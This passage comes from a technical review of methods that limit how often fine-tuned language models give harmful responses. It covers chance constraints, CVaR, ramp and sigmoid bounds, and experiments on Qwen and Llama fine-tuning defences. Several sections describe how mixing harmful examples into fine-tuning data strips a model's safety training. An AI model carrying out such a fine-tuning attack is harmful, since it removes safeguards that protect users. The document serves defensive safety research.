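EVaR instead allows any shift whose KL divergence from the original distribution is at most ln(1/α). Policy A's harmful share could then reach about 77%, which is why its EVaR is so high. If a policy's CVaR is at most zero, its average score would stay at or below zero even if some risky prompts became 20 times as common. This gives some protection against users who seek out those prompts, but only up to a 20-fold increase and only for the average score.

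All of this assumes that the size of a harm score is meaningful. Rescaling the scores without moving any across the threshold leaves a chance constraint unchanged, but it can change the CVaR a great deal. The cost model in *Safe RLHF* was trained on rankings and safety labels, so there is no reason to think that a response with a score of 10 is ten times as harmful as one with a score of 1. If the scores are reliable only for ordering responses, a CVaR constraint may rule out a useful model just because of how the scores happen to be scaled.

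Capping the scores makes the bound less conservative. If policy A's scores are capped at +4, its ramp bound falls from 11% to exactly 5%, and any lower cap lets the policy pass with some margin. Capping doesn't change the violation probability, so the bound is still valid. To choose the cap, the developer has to decide how much extra weight to give a severe violation, a decision they would face even without a formula.

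### Smaller limits and heavier tails

Developers may want a limit α far below 5%, so it matters whether a conservative bound reduces performance more or less as α shrinks. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, answer this for problems such as electricity supply, where a stricter limit requires more capacity. They compare the cheapest plan under a CVaR constraint with the cheapest plan under the chance constraint.

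The answer depends on the tails of the uncertain demand. If extreme values become rare quickly, as in a bell curve or an exponential distribution, the ratio of the two costs approaches 1 as α approaches zero. If the probability of exceeding a level v falls only like v^(−γ), for some γ above 1, the ratio approaches

(1 − 1/γ)^(−r),

where r describes how the required decisions grow with demand. With γ = 3 and capacity in proportion to demand (r = 1), the CVaR plan costs 1.5 times as much as necessary.

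An example with a single source of demand shows why. If demand follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the capacity needed for a violation probability of α is ln(1/α), and the CVaR constraint adds exactly 1 whatever α is. At a 5% limit, the required capacity rises from 3.0 to 4.0 units, or by a third. At one in a million, it rises from 13.8 to 14.8, or by 7%. With a heavy tail, the worst outcomes lie further beyond the required capacity as that capacity increases, so the extra margin grows too.

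The two kinds of tail differ much less in violation probability. However small α is, the CVaR plan's violation probability is about 37% of the limit in the exponential example and about 30% in a heavy-tailed one with γ = 3. So with light tails, the planner also stays well below the limit, but gives up little by doing so. The exponential bound is useless for these heavy tails because the average of exp(βz) is infinite.

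Deo and Murthy tested the theory on a transport network. The CVaR decisions were about 1.12 times the optimal ones when demand was light-tailed and 1.93 times when it was heavy-tailed with γ = 3. Both figures exceed the theoretical values of 1 and 1.5, which hold only as α approaches zero.

They also found a simple way to recover most of the loss. The CVaR solution was nearly a scaled-up copy of the optimal one, so they scaled it down until its violation probability rose to α. This reduced the excess cost by 50 to 120 percentage points with heavy tails and by 5 to 15 with light ones. The method requires a reliable way to calculate each scaled plan's violation probability.

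Much of this may not carry over to harm scores. A planner can add capacity to gain a safety margin, but a language model has no comparable setting that moves all its scores away from the threshold. If harmful responses keep scoring +10 and harmless ones −1, the ramp overstates the probability elevenfold at every α. A developer also can't scale back a network's parameters and expect a slightly less cautious model. The closest equivalent would be to train several models with looser limits on the surrogate, perhaps 10% or 20% for a target of 5%, and test their violation probabilities directly on fresh prompts.

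### Tighter bounds that are not convex

The ramp overstates the risk of policy A because it keeps rising after it reaches 1. A bound that leveled off at 1 would count each violation only once, however severe, but a function that rises and then levels off isn't convex.

One such bound subtracts one ramp from another:

[max(z + ε, 0) − max(z, 0)] / ε.

It is 0 up to z = −ε, rises to 1 at z = 0 and stays there. With ε = 1, it gives exactly 1% for policy A and 30% for policy B, because neither policy has any scores between −1 and 0. This example favors the method. If policy A's harmless responses scored −0.1 instead of −1, each would count as 0.9 of a violation and the bound would be about 90%. Reducing ε to 0.1 would make the bound exact again.

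Cao and Zavala (2020), in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs*, instead use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Their version, SigVaR, replaces the label with

max(2(1 + μ) / (μ + e^(−sz)) − 1, 0),

where s controls how steeply the curve rises, and a larger μ brings its upper level closer to 1. With μ = 100 and s = 10, the bound for policy A is 1.02%. Cao and Zavala prove that SigVaR never understates the violation probability, and that it can come as close to the exact constraint as the planner likes.

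The two parameters are hard to choose. A gentle curve can be so conservative that no decision satisfies the constraint. A steep one is nearly a jump, which causes numerical trouble for methods that rely on slopes. The slope of the sigmoid above is practically zero at the scores of policy A's harmful responses, so with such a method, reducing a score from +10 to +9 would count as practically no improvement, even though it may be the first step towards making the response harmless. The ramp, by contrast, has the same slope at +10 as at +1.

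Cao and Zavala get around this by first solving the problem under a CVaR constraint. They use the result to set the sigmoid's initial parameters, then solve a series of problems with progressively tighter sigmoids. The method generally finds only a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve. They point out that CVaR has the same weakness when the underlying functions are nonconvex, which is the case for neural networks.

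### What survives in a language model

A surrogate that is convex in the harm score isn't necessarily convex in the parameters θ. In the toy network with two parameters, if harmful responses score +1 and harmless ones −1, the ramp bound on harmful requests is about 1.3% at the two equivalent settings and 100% at their midpoint. Nemirovski and Shapiro's convexity proof doesn't apply to this network because it requires each case's score to be convex in the decision variables, here θ.

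Nor does a pooled limit need a surrogate to make it convex in the response probabilities, because it already is. CVaR actually destroys this property, so a mixture of two passing policies can fail. Consider two policies with a harm probability of 2.5% each:

- Policy C scores +1 on its harmful responses and −1 on the rest.
- Policy D scores +10 on its harmful responses and −10 on the rest.

At α = 5%, policies C and D both have a CVaR of zero, because harmful and harmless scores cancel out within the worst 5%. In an even mixture, the worst 5% consists of 1.25% at +10, 1.25% at +1 and 2.5% at −1, because D's very harmless responses no longer fall within it. The CVaR rises to 2.25 and the mixture fails, although its harm probability is still 2.5%. It fails because no single β works for both policies, since C passes with β = 1 and D with β = 0.1. A developer who fixes β in advance avoids this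 problem because the constraint is then linear in the policy, but a poorly chosen β makes the bound much looser.

What a surrogate can still offer is a training signal from near misses. Training can use the score-function gradient with ψ in place of the yes-or-no label:

E[ψ(βz) · ∇log π(y|x)].

This needs only the values of ψ, so the flat top of a sigmoid is not a problem, because a severe response still gets a weight of about 1. Suppose the judge gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and that 0.75 and above count as harmful. A ramp with β = 2, centred on 0.75, weights these scores 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If a model produces a harmful response once in 10,000 responses but a near miss, scoring 0.5, 2% of the time, a batch of 512 will usually contain no harmful responses but about ten near misses, and training can make those near misses less likely.

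The same near misses make the bound conservative. In this example they add a percentage point to it, so for a model that just meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, the bound is about a hundred times the limit. To bring the bound under the limit, training would have to make near misses almost as rare as harmful responses, and the extra signal would fade as they became rarer. Whether training reduces harm before then depends on whether near misses and harmful responses have the same causes. Lowering the probability of vague hints about explosives may also reduce explicit instructions, but it may do nothing about an unrelated failure that appears only in one language.

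The steep bounds also make the gradient noisier. With β = 1, a response that scores +10 gets a weight of 11 under the ramp and about 22,000 under the exponential. Under the exponential, a single such response could dominate the gradient of a batch.

Developers must also estimate the surrogate from samples, and the estimate can be too low. Geng and Xie warn that constraining the CVaR of a sample may not keep the true violation probability within the limit, and that the number of samples needed to do so is unknown. A sample of 100 responses from policy A contains no harmful responses 37% of the time. The estimated CVaR is then −1, although the true value is 1.2. If α is smaller than one divided by the number of responses, the estimated CVaR is the highest score in the sample, so it can't reflect anything worse than what the developer has already seen.

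With a yes-or-no judge, there are no near misses and no degrees of severity, so a surrogate has nothing to work with. Suppose the developer scores harmful responses +1 and harmless ones −1. At the best β, the ramp bound is 2p, and the exponential bound is

2 × √(p(1 − p)).

A 5% limit on the ramp bound then keeps the harm probability p at or below 2.5%, and the same limit on the exponential bound keeps p at or below about 0.06%. Neither bound uses any information beyond p. Scoring harmful responses +0.01 instead of +1 reduces the ramp bound to 1.01p, so computing it is practically the same as counting the harmful responses.

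## What happened when language models were fine-tuned under a chance constraint?

In September 2026, Entesari and Fazlyab applied the ramp bound to the fine-tuning of real language models. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a particular task, and it can undo the model's safety training. This worries companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *Antibody* that a few harmful examples in an upload, planted or accidental, can be enough to undo the safety training.

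### Which probability the constraint limits

The constraint uses a fixed set of safety examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a safe answer. For each example, let

Δ = log π₀(safe answer | prompt) − log π(safe answer | prompt),

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π the model now. Δ is positive if fine-tuning has made the safe answer less likely. At most a share α of the examples may have a Δ above τ.

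Entesari and Fazlyab set α to 5% and τ to 0.1, so an example counts as a violation once its safe answer has lost more than about 9.5% of its original probability. This threshold is strict because they define an answer's log-probability as a sum over its tokens. A 50-token answer reaches it with an average probability loss of 0.2% per token.

For training, they replaced the count of violations with the ramp max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) and set β to 10. With these numbers the ramp simplifies to 10 · max(Δ, 0), and keeping its average at or below 5% means

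average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

The training constraint therefore limits an average. Unlike with an ordinary limit on the average of Δ, answers that became more likely can't offset those that became less likely. By Markov's inequality, the constraint implies the 5% limit. But every answer that became less likely gets the same weight in the gradient, whether its Δ is 0.001 or 10.

### Correcting the gradient at every step

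Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction −∇L, where L is the loss on the task data. Let g be the average ramp value minus α, so that a model is allowed when g ≤ 0. At every step, the method looks for the direction d closest to −∇L that satisfies

∇g · d ≤ −κg.

The left side is the rate at which g changes along d. On the boundary of the allowed set, where g = 0, g must not rise. Inside the set it may rise, but more slowly the closer it is to zero, and outside the set it has to fall. If −∇L already meets the condition, the step stays as it is. Otherwise the closest direction is

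d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖².

Suppose a model with two parameters is on the boundary, where ∇g is (1, 1), and fine-tuning would move it along (1, 0). That move would raise g at a rate of 1. The formula gives λ = ½ and a corrected direction of (½, −½), along which g stays constant.

The condition comes from control engineering, where it keeps machines out of dangerous states. *Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2022) had already applied it to optimization, with a correction that is close to zero deep inside the allowed set and grows towards the boundary. The λ in the formula resembles the penalty weight in *Safe RLHF*, but the method recomputes λ at each step from the current gradients, whereas a penalty weight builds up only after violations have occurred.

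A model that started inside the allowed set would stay there if its parameters moved continuously and g and its gradient were known exactly, but real training moves in finite steps. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so a single step may use up all the remaining room below the limit and should correct any violation, as far as a linear approximation holds.

They also estimated g and ∇g from only ten safety examples per step. If 10% of all the examples, twice the allowed share, were above τ, 35% of such batches would contain none of them. But one answer with a Δ of 0.06 puts a batch of ten over the limit even if the other nine haven't changed. They suggest adding a small buffer to the estimate of g, but list no value for it among their settings. Their optimizer, AdamW, also rescales the step for each parameter and blends in earlier steps, so the model may not move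 exactly along d. They do not report the share of safety examples above τ after training, so it is unclear whether the 5% limit held even on those examples.

### Three models, three tasks and half the data harmful

The experiments used Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was first aligned with three passes over 5,000 prompts with safe answers from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers with human safety labels. The aligned model then served as π₀, and the constraint used the same 5,000 examples.

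Fine-tuning took 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half from one of three tasks and half harmful requests with compliant answers. The tasks were SST-2 (judging whether a text is positive or negative), AG News (sorting news items into four topics) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Each model then answered 700 harmful prompts not used in training. A judge, beaver-dam-7b, gave each response a probability for every category of harm, and a response counted as harmful if any of these exceeded 0.4. Accuracy was measured on 200 test questions per task.

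Entesari and Fazlyab compared their method with undefended training and other defenses. The two defenses that came closest to their method on harm both restrict how the parameters may change. After training, SafeLoRA projects the changes in some layers onto directions associated with safety. *AsFT* uses the difference between the parameters of an aligned and an unaligned model as a safe direction, and penalizes movement at right angles to it during training.

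Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful responses, followed by the task accuracy in percent. Figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Training | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | aligned only | 35.0 / 94.0 | 35.0 / 89.0 | 35.0 / 17.0 |
| | undefended | 54.6 / 97.3 | 54.5 / 89.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 |
| | SafeLoRA | 36.3 / 95.2 | 35.8 / 89.8 | 35.8 / 13.5 |
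| | AsFT | 37.1 / 95.2 | 37.4 / 90.7 | 34.8 / 13.8 |
| | chance constraint | 34.0 / 95.7 | 34.0 / 92.7 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen 9B | aligned only | 54.6 / 98.0 | 54.6 / 85.5 | 54.6 / 25.0 |
| | undefended | 67.0 / 98.0 | 67.2 / 90.3 | 68.1 / 30.0 |
| | SafeLoRA | 53.1 / 96.7 | 50.9 / 88.5 | 50.1 / 25.8 |
| | AsFT | 52.9 / 97.2 | 54.7 / 89.2 | 52.9 / 23.5 |
| | chance constraint | 53.9 / 95.7 | 53.6 / 90.2 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
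| Llama 8B | aligned only | 78.6 / 83.0 | 78.6 / 85.0 | 78.6 / 17.5 |
| | undefended | 91.0 / 99.5 | 91.5 / 98.0 | 89.4 / 35.5 |
| | SafeLoRA | 79.4 / 87.8 | 79.0 / 91.0 | 77.8 / 17.3 |
| | AsFT | 80.0 / 98.2 | 80.1 / 89.2 | 79.6 / 20.5 |
| | chance constraint | 77.6 / 98.5 | 78.5 / 92.8 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

Fine-tuning without a defense raised the harm rate by 11 to 29 percentage points. Under the chance constraint, the rate stayed within one point of the aligned model's in all nine cases, even with half the training data harmful. The share of harmful data also had little effect under the constraint. On SST-2 with the 4B model, raising that share from 5% to 50% increased the harm rate from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint and from 42.5% to 54.6% without a defense.

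But SafeLoRA limited harm about as well as the chance constraint did, with a lower harm rate in five of the nine cases, including all three for the 9B model. AsFT had a lower rate than the chance constraint in three. The chance constraint had no clear advantage on the most severe responses either. For the 4B model, the judge's 90th-percentile harm probability was slightly lower under SafeLoRA on every task.

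The chance constraint stands out for its accuracy, but the two classification tasks are a poor test of this. The three models already scored between 91.5% and 100% on them before this training, so they had little left to learn. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety tests of this kind should fine-tune towards a specific gain in ability, because otherwise the choice of set-up is arbitrary.

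GSM8K comes closer to that. The chance constraint gave higher accuracy than SafeLoRA and AsFT on all three models, and harm rates were similar except on the 9B model, where SafeLoRA's was almost five points lower. The 4B model's results are unstable, though. Its accuracy averaged 26.7% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 11 points, and a separate run in the appendix reached only 14.0%, lower than the aligned model's accuracy before fine-tuning. The advantage is much steadier with 5% to 25% harmful data, where the chance constraint gave 38% to 40% accuracy and the other two methods gave about 15% or less.

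In that milder setting, however, a developer might prefer SafeGrad, which removes conflicts between the task gradient and a safety gradient at each step. With 5% harmful data, it reached 62.3% accuracy and 41.5% harm, compared with 39.5% accuracy and 38.6% harm under the chance constraint. Entesari and Fazlyab restrict the comparison to methods that keep harm at the aligned model's level, but their own method's 38.6% is also above that model's 35.0%. The choice depends on whether the model's intended use justifies accepting three more points of harm for 23 more points of accuracy.

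The researchers conclude that developers should limit how often safety failures occur rather than the average of Δ. The experiments don't isolate the effect of that choice, because no run applied the same gradient correction to a constraint on the average. The good results may come from correcting the gradient at every step, whatever the exact constraint.

The correction roughly doubles the time per training step, from 137 to 282 milliseconds on the 4B model, because it needs a second gradient. AsFT took 526 milliseconds. To save time, they also tried a primal-dual variant that alternates between updating the model and updating a penalty weight. They had developed this scheme with others in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025). The variant's accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the correction's. Harm was about the same on SST-2 (31.1% against 31.7%) but higher on AG News (34.6% against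 32.4%) and GSM8K (38.0% against 30.3%). Even the GSM8K difference may be partly chance, because results there vary so much between seeds.

### Why a 5% tolerance left harm at 34%, 54% and 78%

On SST-2, the rates of harmful responses were 34.0%, 53.9% and 77.6%, although a reader might expect a chance constraint with α = 5% to keep the rate at or below 5%.

Much of the explanation is that the constraint limits how far the model may slip from π₀, which was itself often harmful. The alignment stage even raised the harm rate of two models, from 43.4% to 54.6% for the 9B model and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama. Entesari and Fazlyab don't explain why. Poor training settings are one possible cause. The alignment stage used a learning rate 50 times higher than the fine-tuning that followed, and Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor settings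 often cause the safety losses people blame on fine-tuning itself.

The measured rates also depend on the judge. The original Llama model scored 55.3% here, against 1.6% in the test by Angell and colleagues without random sampling. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so the absolute rates mean little outside their own experiment. For the 4B model on SST-2, raising the judge's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.5 would have lowered the rate from 34% to about 25%. Llama's rate would have changed much less, because the median harm probability of its responses was 0.785. The safe answers, harmful training data, test prompts and judge all came from the BeaverTails project. *Token Buncher* (2025), which studies a related attack, used the same judge but added a second one and prompts from other benchmarks to guard against overfitting in the evaluation.

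A better starting model and a better judge would still leave a gap, because the likelihood of a given safe answer doesn't determine how often the model answers harmfully. Suppose a model responds to a request for malware in three ways:

| Response | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| the safe answer in the dataset | 1% | 1% |
| some other refusal | 89% | 9% |
| working malware | 10% | 90% |

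The probability of the dataset's answer hasn't changed, so Δ is zero and the example passes, even though harm has risen from 10% to 90%. If the dataset's answer were "I can't help with that" and the model switched from that to "I won't help with that", Δ would be large and the example would fail, although neither answer is harmful.

More generally, if the safe answer had probability p₀ at the start, an example that passes with τ = 0.1 guarantees only that

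harm probability ≤ 1 − 0.905 · p₀.

For a p₀ of 1%, that is 99.1%. A particular answer of several sentences usually has a probability far below 1%, so the guarantee is almost meaningless.

In a real network, different refusals share the same parameters, and their probabilities tend to rise and fall together. That is presumably why harm stayed so close to the aligned model's rate in the main experiments. But this pattern did not hold in another experiment in the same paper, which used the alignment stage of Antibody, a defense by Nguyen and colleagues. That stage trains the model so that harmful examples have little effect on its parameters. (Antibody also has a fine-tuning stage that gives less weight to examples that look harmful.) The alignment stage produced much safer starting models, which Entesari and Fazlyab then fine-tuned under their own constraint. The harm rate rose by 12 to 22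 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and task. With the 4B model on SST-2, it rose from 20.4% to 37.8%.

They acknowledge that the likelihood of the safe answers evidently doesn't capture all of the extra safety, and that a safer starting model may need a smaller τ than the one they tuned for the ordinary aligned model. On GSM8K, the combination still left the model less harmful than any other defense they tested. Antibody with both of its own stages left the model less harmful than the chance constraint on the ordinary aligned model did in eight of nine cases, though Antibody started from a safer model.

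The tolerance α also had no visible effect on harm. In a search over settings for the 4B model on SST-2, α values of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% gave harm rates of 31.3%, 32.0%, 30.0% and 31.4%. Entesari and Fazlyab count this as robustness, and it does spare developers some tuning, but at least on this task, developers could not halve the harm rate by lowering α. Reducing β from 10 to 1 made the constraint far stricter, since the average safe answer then had to become more than twice as likely as before fine-tuning, but the harm rate fell only to 30.3%, with no loss of accuracy.

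One possible improvement is to protect the parts of an answer that matter most. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) pick out characteristic tokens from refusals and regularize them during fine-tuning. Applying this method to the chance constraint could keep a change of wording from counting as a violation, but the constraint would still cover only text chosen in advance.

### From given answers to the model's own

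Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge this limitation and propose, as future work, scoring the model's own responses with a reward model and placing the chance constraint on those scores. The constraint would then again apply to the violation probability P[c(x,y) > τ], as measured by the reward model.

The advantage of using the likelihood of a given answer is that every safety example yields an exact gradient at every step. If the constraint used the model's own responses instead, training would have to generate text for each correction and use the noisier score-function gradient. If the judge only labeled responses harmful or harmless, a batch of ten harmless responses would give a ∇g of zero, and the method would have no direction in which to correct the step. Graded judgments should help. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that safety training on a judge's probabilities worked less well when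 the researchers converted them to yes-or-no labels.

Han already limits harm in a model's own responses, using an adjustable penalty instead of a corrected gradient. Stricter limits led to less harm on new adversarial prompts. Budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% produced harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%, in the same order on each of the four benchmarks. A person who didn't know the judge's verdicts labeled 200 of the responses, and the rates projected from those labels were somewhat higher, at 12.9%, 9.1% and 8.2%, but in the same order. The run with the 5% budget had not reached its limit when training stopped after 80 steps. Its estimated harm rate on training prompts was still 9%, and the penalty was still rising.

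## How do other training methods limit harm beyond the average?

Han's limit on an average also limits the harm rate, but when harm scores can be negative, harmless responses can cancel out harmful ones. Five methods published between 2024 and 2026 reshape or replace the average to limit harm more directly. The developer doesn't set a tolerated violation probability in any of them, so any limit on that probability has to follow from what the method constrains.

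### Counting only the positive part

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this canceling "safety compensation" and shows its effect in training. On one set of prompts, Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero while nearly half of its responses were harmful. Safe RLHF, which limits the average, brought little further improvement there. Late in training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still harmful under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under the paper's method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO).

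RePO goes back to the rule that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and response, and rewrites it as

E[max(c(x,y), 0)] = 0.

The rule averages the positive part of the score, which is never negative, so harmless responses cannot offset harmful ones. The average is zero only if harmful responses have probability zero. The rule is therefore a chance constraint with α = 0.

A language model cannot meet it exactly. It gives every token some probability, however small, so unless the software cuts off the unlikely tokens, every harmful text has some probability too. Slater's condition also fails, because no policy can push the average positive part below zero and so have room to spare. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use a penalty weight that can only grow:

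λ ← min(λ + s · average of max(c, 0) in the batch, λ_max).

λ was capped at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama-3.2-3B. Once λ reaches its cap, training maximizes the reward minus a fixed multiple of the average positive part. This trades off helpfulness against harm, and how much harm remains depends on the cap.

A developer could instead set a small positive limit on the average positive part. On its own, this says nothing about how often harm occurs. A policy whose responses all score +0.001 has an average positive part of 0.001 and a violation probability of 100%. But if every harmful response scores at least m, Markov's inequality gives

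P[c(x,y) > 0] ≤ E[max(c(x,y), 0)] / m.

With m = 0.5, limiting the average positive part to 0.025 guarantees a violation probability of at most 5%. Policy B scores +0.5 on 30% of its responses, so its average positive part is 0.15 and the bound gives exactly 30%. Policy A scores +10 on 1% of its responses, so its average positive part is 0.1 and it fails the 0.025 limit despite its low violation probability.

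Few judges come with a known gap between harmless and harmful scores. The developer can create the margin by counting from −m instead of zero. Requiring

E[max(c(x,y) + m, 0)] ≤ α · m

keeps the violation probability at or below α, whatever the judge's scores look like near the threshold. This is the ramp bound with β = 1/m, the form that Entesari and Fazlyab used.

RePO's code also differs from its formula. It uses the difference between a response's actual cost and the cost predicted by a second network, the critic. Subtracting the prediction would be fine if the cost term applied to every response, but RePO applies it only to harmful ones. If the critic predicts 5 and a harmful response has an actual cost of 2, the difference is −3, and the cost term makes that response more likely. A harmless response to the same prompt doesn't get this boost. The problem should fade once the predicted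 costs fall below zero.

### A penalty that switches off

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a positive part, but they take it after averaging. Their method maximizes

E[R(x,y)] − λ · max(E[c(x,y)] − d, 0),

where d is the limit on the average and λ stays fixed. Harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. With d = 0, policy B's average of −0.55 incurs no penalty, whereas RePO would penalize its positive part of 0.15. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint holds on average and not for each response.

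Their cost model makes this less of a problem. They trained it on yes-or-no labels, and its scores run from 0 to 1. If the scores are accurate probabilities of harm, the limit d on the average score also limits the harm rate, as in Han's method. If they are not, Markov's inequality still guarantees that at most a share 2d of responses score above the 0.5 cut-off. This bound is useful at d = 0.05, where it is 10%, but not at d = 0.5, where it is 100%.

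With the fixed penalty, the developer doesn't have to find an exact weight, an advantage that Pandit and colleagues don't mention. In the earlier example, the cautious model has a usefulness of 60, and the bold one has a usefulness of 80 and a harm probability of 2%. Under a 1% limit, the best policy is an even split between them, but no ordinary penalty weight makes that split the only best choice. If the penalty applies only above the limit and λ is 2,000, the bold model scores 80 − 2,000 × 0.01 = 60, the cautious model scores 60, and the even split scores 70. The even split is best for any λ above 1,000.

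The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about this penalty. Under this theorem, if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit. The proof claims that a policy exceeding the limit by more than ε has a penalized value below zero, and that a policy within the limit has a value of at least zero. The second claim is true only if the policy within the limit has a nonnegative average reward, which the theorem does not assume.

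A small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let R_max be 10, ε be 0.1 and λ be 100. Suppose the best policy within the limit has an average reward of −10, and another policy has an average reward of +10 but exceeds the limit by 0.15. After a penalty of 15, the second policy scores −5, which is higher than −10, even though it exceeds the limit by more than ε. Doubling the required λ to 2R_max/ε fixes the proof, because two average rewards can differ by at most 2R_max.

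Even the repaired theorem covers only an optimal policy, and training a neural network does not guarantee finding one. The theorem also requires very large penalties. With R_max = 10 and harm scores between 0 and 1, keeping the excess to 0.01 would require a λ of 2,000. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment and did not calculate R_max. When they raised λ to 30, all the plotted responses counted as safe, but many had low rewards.

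### Are preference-trained cost models at fault?

Pandit and colleagues also argue that the design of the cost model in Safe RLHF is flawed. Five responses to a prompt have only five safety labels but allow ten comparisons, each of which pushes up the score of the more harmful response. The comparisons might therefore outweigh the labels.

To show this, they fix the score of a very safe response at −0.9 and consider another safe response that people consistently judge slightly more harmful. With about twice as many comparisons as labels, the best-fitting score for the second response is +0.1, which wrongly marks it as harmful.

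The argument has two weaknesses. First, it counts all ten comparisons as if they were between the same two responses, when only one is. In the training loss that the paper attributes to Safe RLHF, every comparison comes with a label for each response. With one label per comparison, the best score for the second response is −0.45, which is on the safe side. The argument also holds the first response's score at −0.9, which creates a conflict that training can avoid. Scores of −20 and −10 would satisfy the comparison and both labels almost perfectly.

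A real network shares parameters across responses and can't set each score freely, so comparisons may still interfere somewhat with learning the safety labels. But Peng and colleagues trained a harmlessness model on the Safe RLHF data that got 86% of the safety labels right and only 67% of the comparisons, which suggests that the comparisons weren't overwhelming the labels.

The paper's evidence about keywords is more persuasive, at least in individual cases. When asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, a model advised calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model marked this response as unsafe, but the new cost model did not. The totals are harder to interpret. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, a Safe RLHF cost model marked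 91% of a Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. The prompts were different, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups also set up the cost model differently or used different thresholds.

### Training on the worst responses

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) optimize CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, instead of the overall average. Their method, risk-averse RLHF, generates a batch of responses and scores them with a single reward model. Early in training it uses the whole batch, so that the model also learns from good responses. It then gradually narrows the selection to a fixed share of the lowest-scoring responses, which was between 20% and 40% in their tests of different settings.

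If the CVaR of the harm score over the worst 20% of outputs is at most zero, the violation probability is at most 20%. But risk-averse RLHF reduces harm in the tail as far as it can without setting such a target, so the developer learns only after training how harmful the worst outputs still are.

Selecting the worst fifth of each batch also doesn't solve the problem of rare harm. When a batch of 512 responses contains no harmful ones, its worst fifth is about 100 harmless responses. The selected share would have to be close to the probability of harm to single out harmful responses, but a share that small would select nothing from most batches.

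The simplified update can also reinforce some of the worst responses. The exact gradient of CVaR weights each selected response by its return minus the return at the boundary of the tail, so it never raises the probability of a response in the tail. Suppose the selected responses have returns of −4, −3, −2 and −1, with the boundary at −1. Their weights are then −3, −2, −1 and 0. Chaudhary and colleagues instead run a standard algorithm on the selected responses, with a critic that learns from the same selection. If the critic predicts their average of −2.5, the weights become −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5, and training reinforces two of the four worst responses.

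They tested the method on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, both already old models at the time. In one task, the model had to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. In two others, which they ran with GPT-2, it had to continue comments or web text without toxic language. Classifiers scored the continuations for sentiment or toxicity. The table gives the average scores of GPT-2's continuations for the prompts that themselves scored worst. Higher scores are better.

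| Training | IMDB sentiment | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Quark, an unlearning method | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse RLHF did best on all three tasks, and the text became only slightly less fluent. But the task scores are averages over the continuations of difficult prompts. The results don't include the share of toxic continuations or the scores of the worst ones. A model's average could rise because most continuations became friendlier, even if a few stayed as toxic as before.

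*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that risk-averse RLHF trains a separate policy for each risk level. It proposes a single policy that takes the desired risk level as an input, so the developer can change the level without retraining. This would suit selecting among finished models, because each setting could be one candidate to test on fresh prompts.

### Risk at every token

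Risk-averse RLHF measures the risk of whole responses, while *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures risk token by token. Ordinary reinforcement learning values a partial response by the average outcome of its possible continuations. Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment instead uses a risk measure, such as CVaR or entropic risk, at each token. The value at each token depends on the value at the next, so the risk measures are nested. The method uses this nested measure in a constrained optimization problem, which it solves in stages, first aligning the model for reward and then adding safety.

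Zhang and colleagues choose nested measures because these satisfy a Bellman equation, which links the value of each step to that of the next, so training can adjust one token at a time. Risk measures for whole responses are easier to interpret but generally lead to policies that depend on the history. That dependence is less of a drawback for language models than for robots, since a language model already takes all the preceding text as input.

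Zhang and colleagues report that the method suppresses rare but severe harmful responses while keeping the model helpful. However, nested CVaR doesn't by itself limit the probability of a violation. Suppose harmful responses score +1, harmless ones score −7, and the nested CVaR uses a 20% tail. The first token leads to certain harm 10% of the time, and otherwise the rest of the response is harmful 15% of the time. The nested CVaR is then 0, even though 23.5% of responses are harmful.

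- After the dangerous first token, the value is +1.
- After any other first token, the worst 20% consists of 15% at +1 and 5% at −7, which averages −1.
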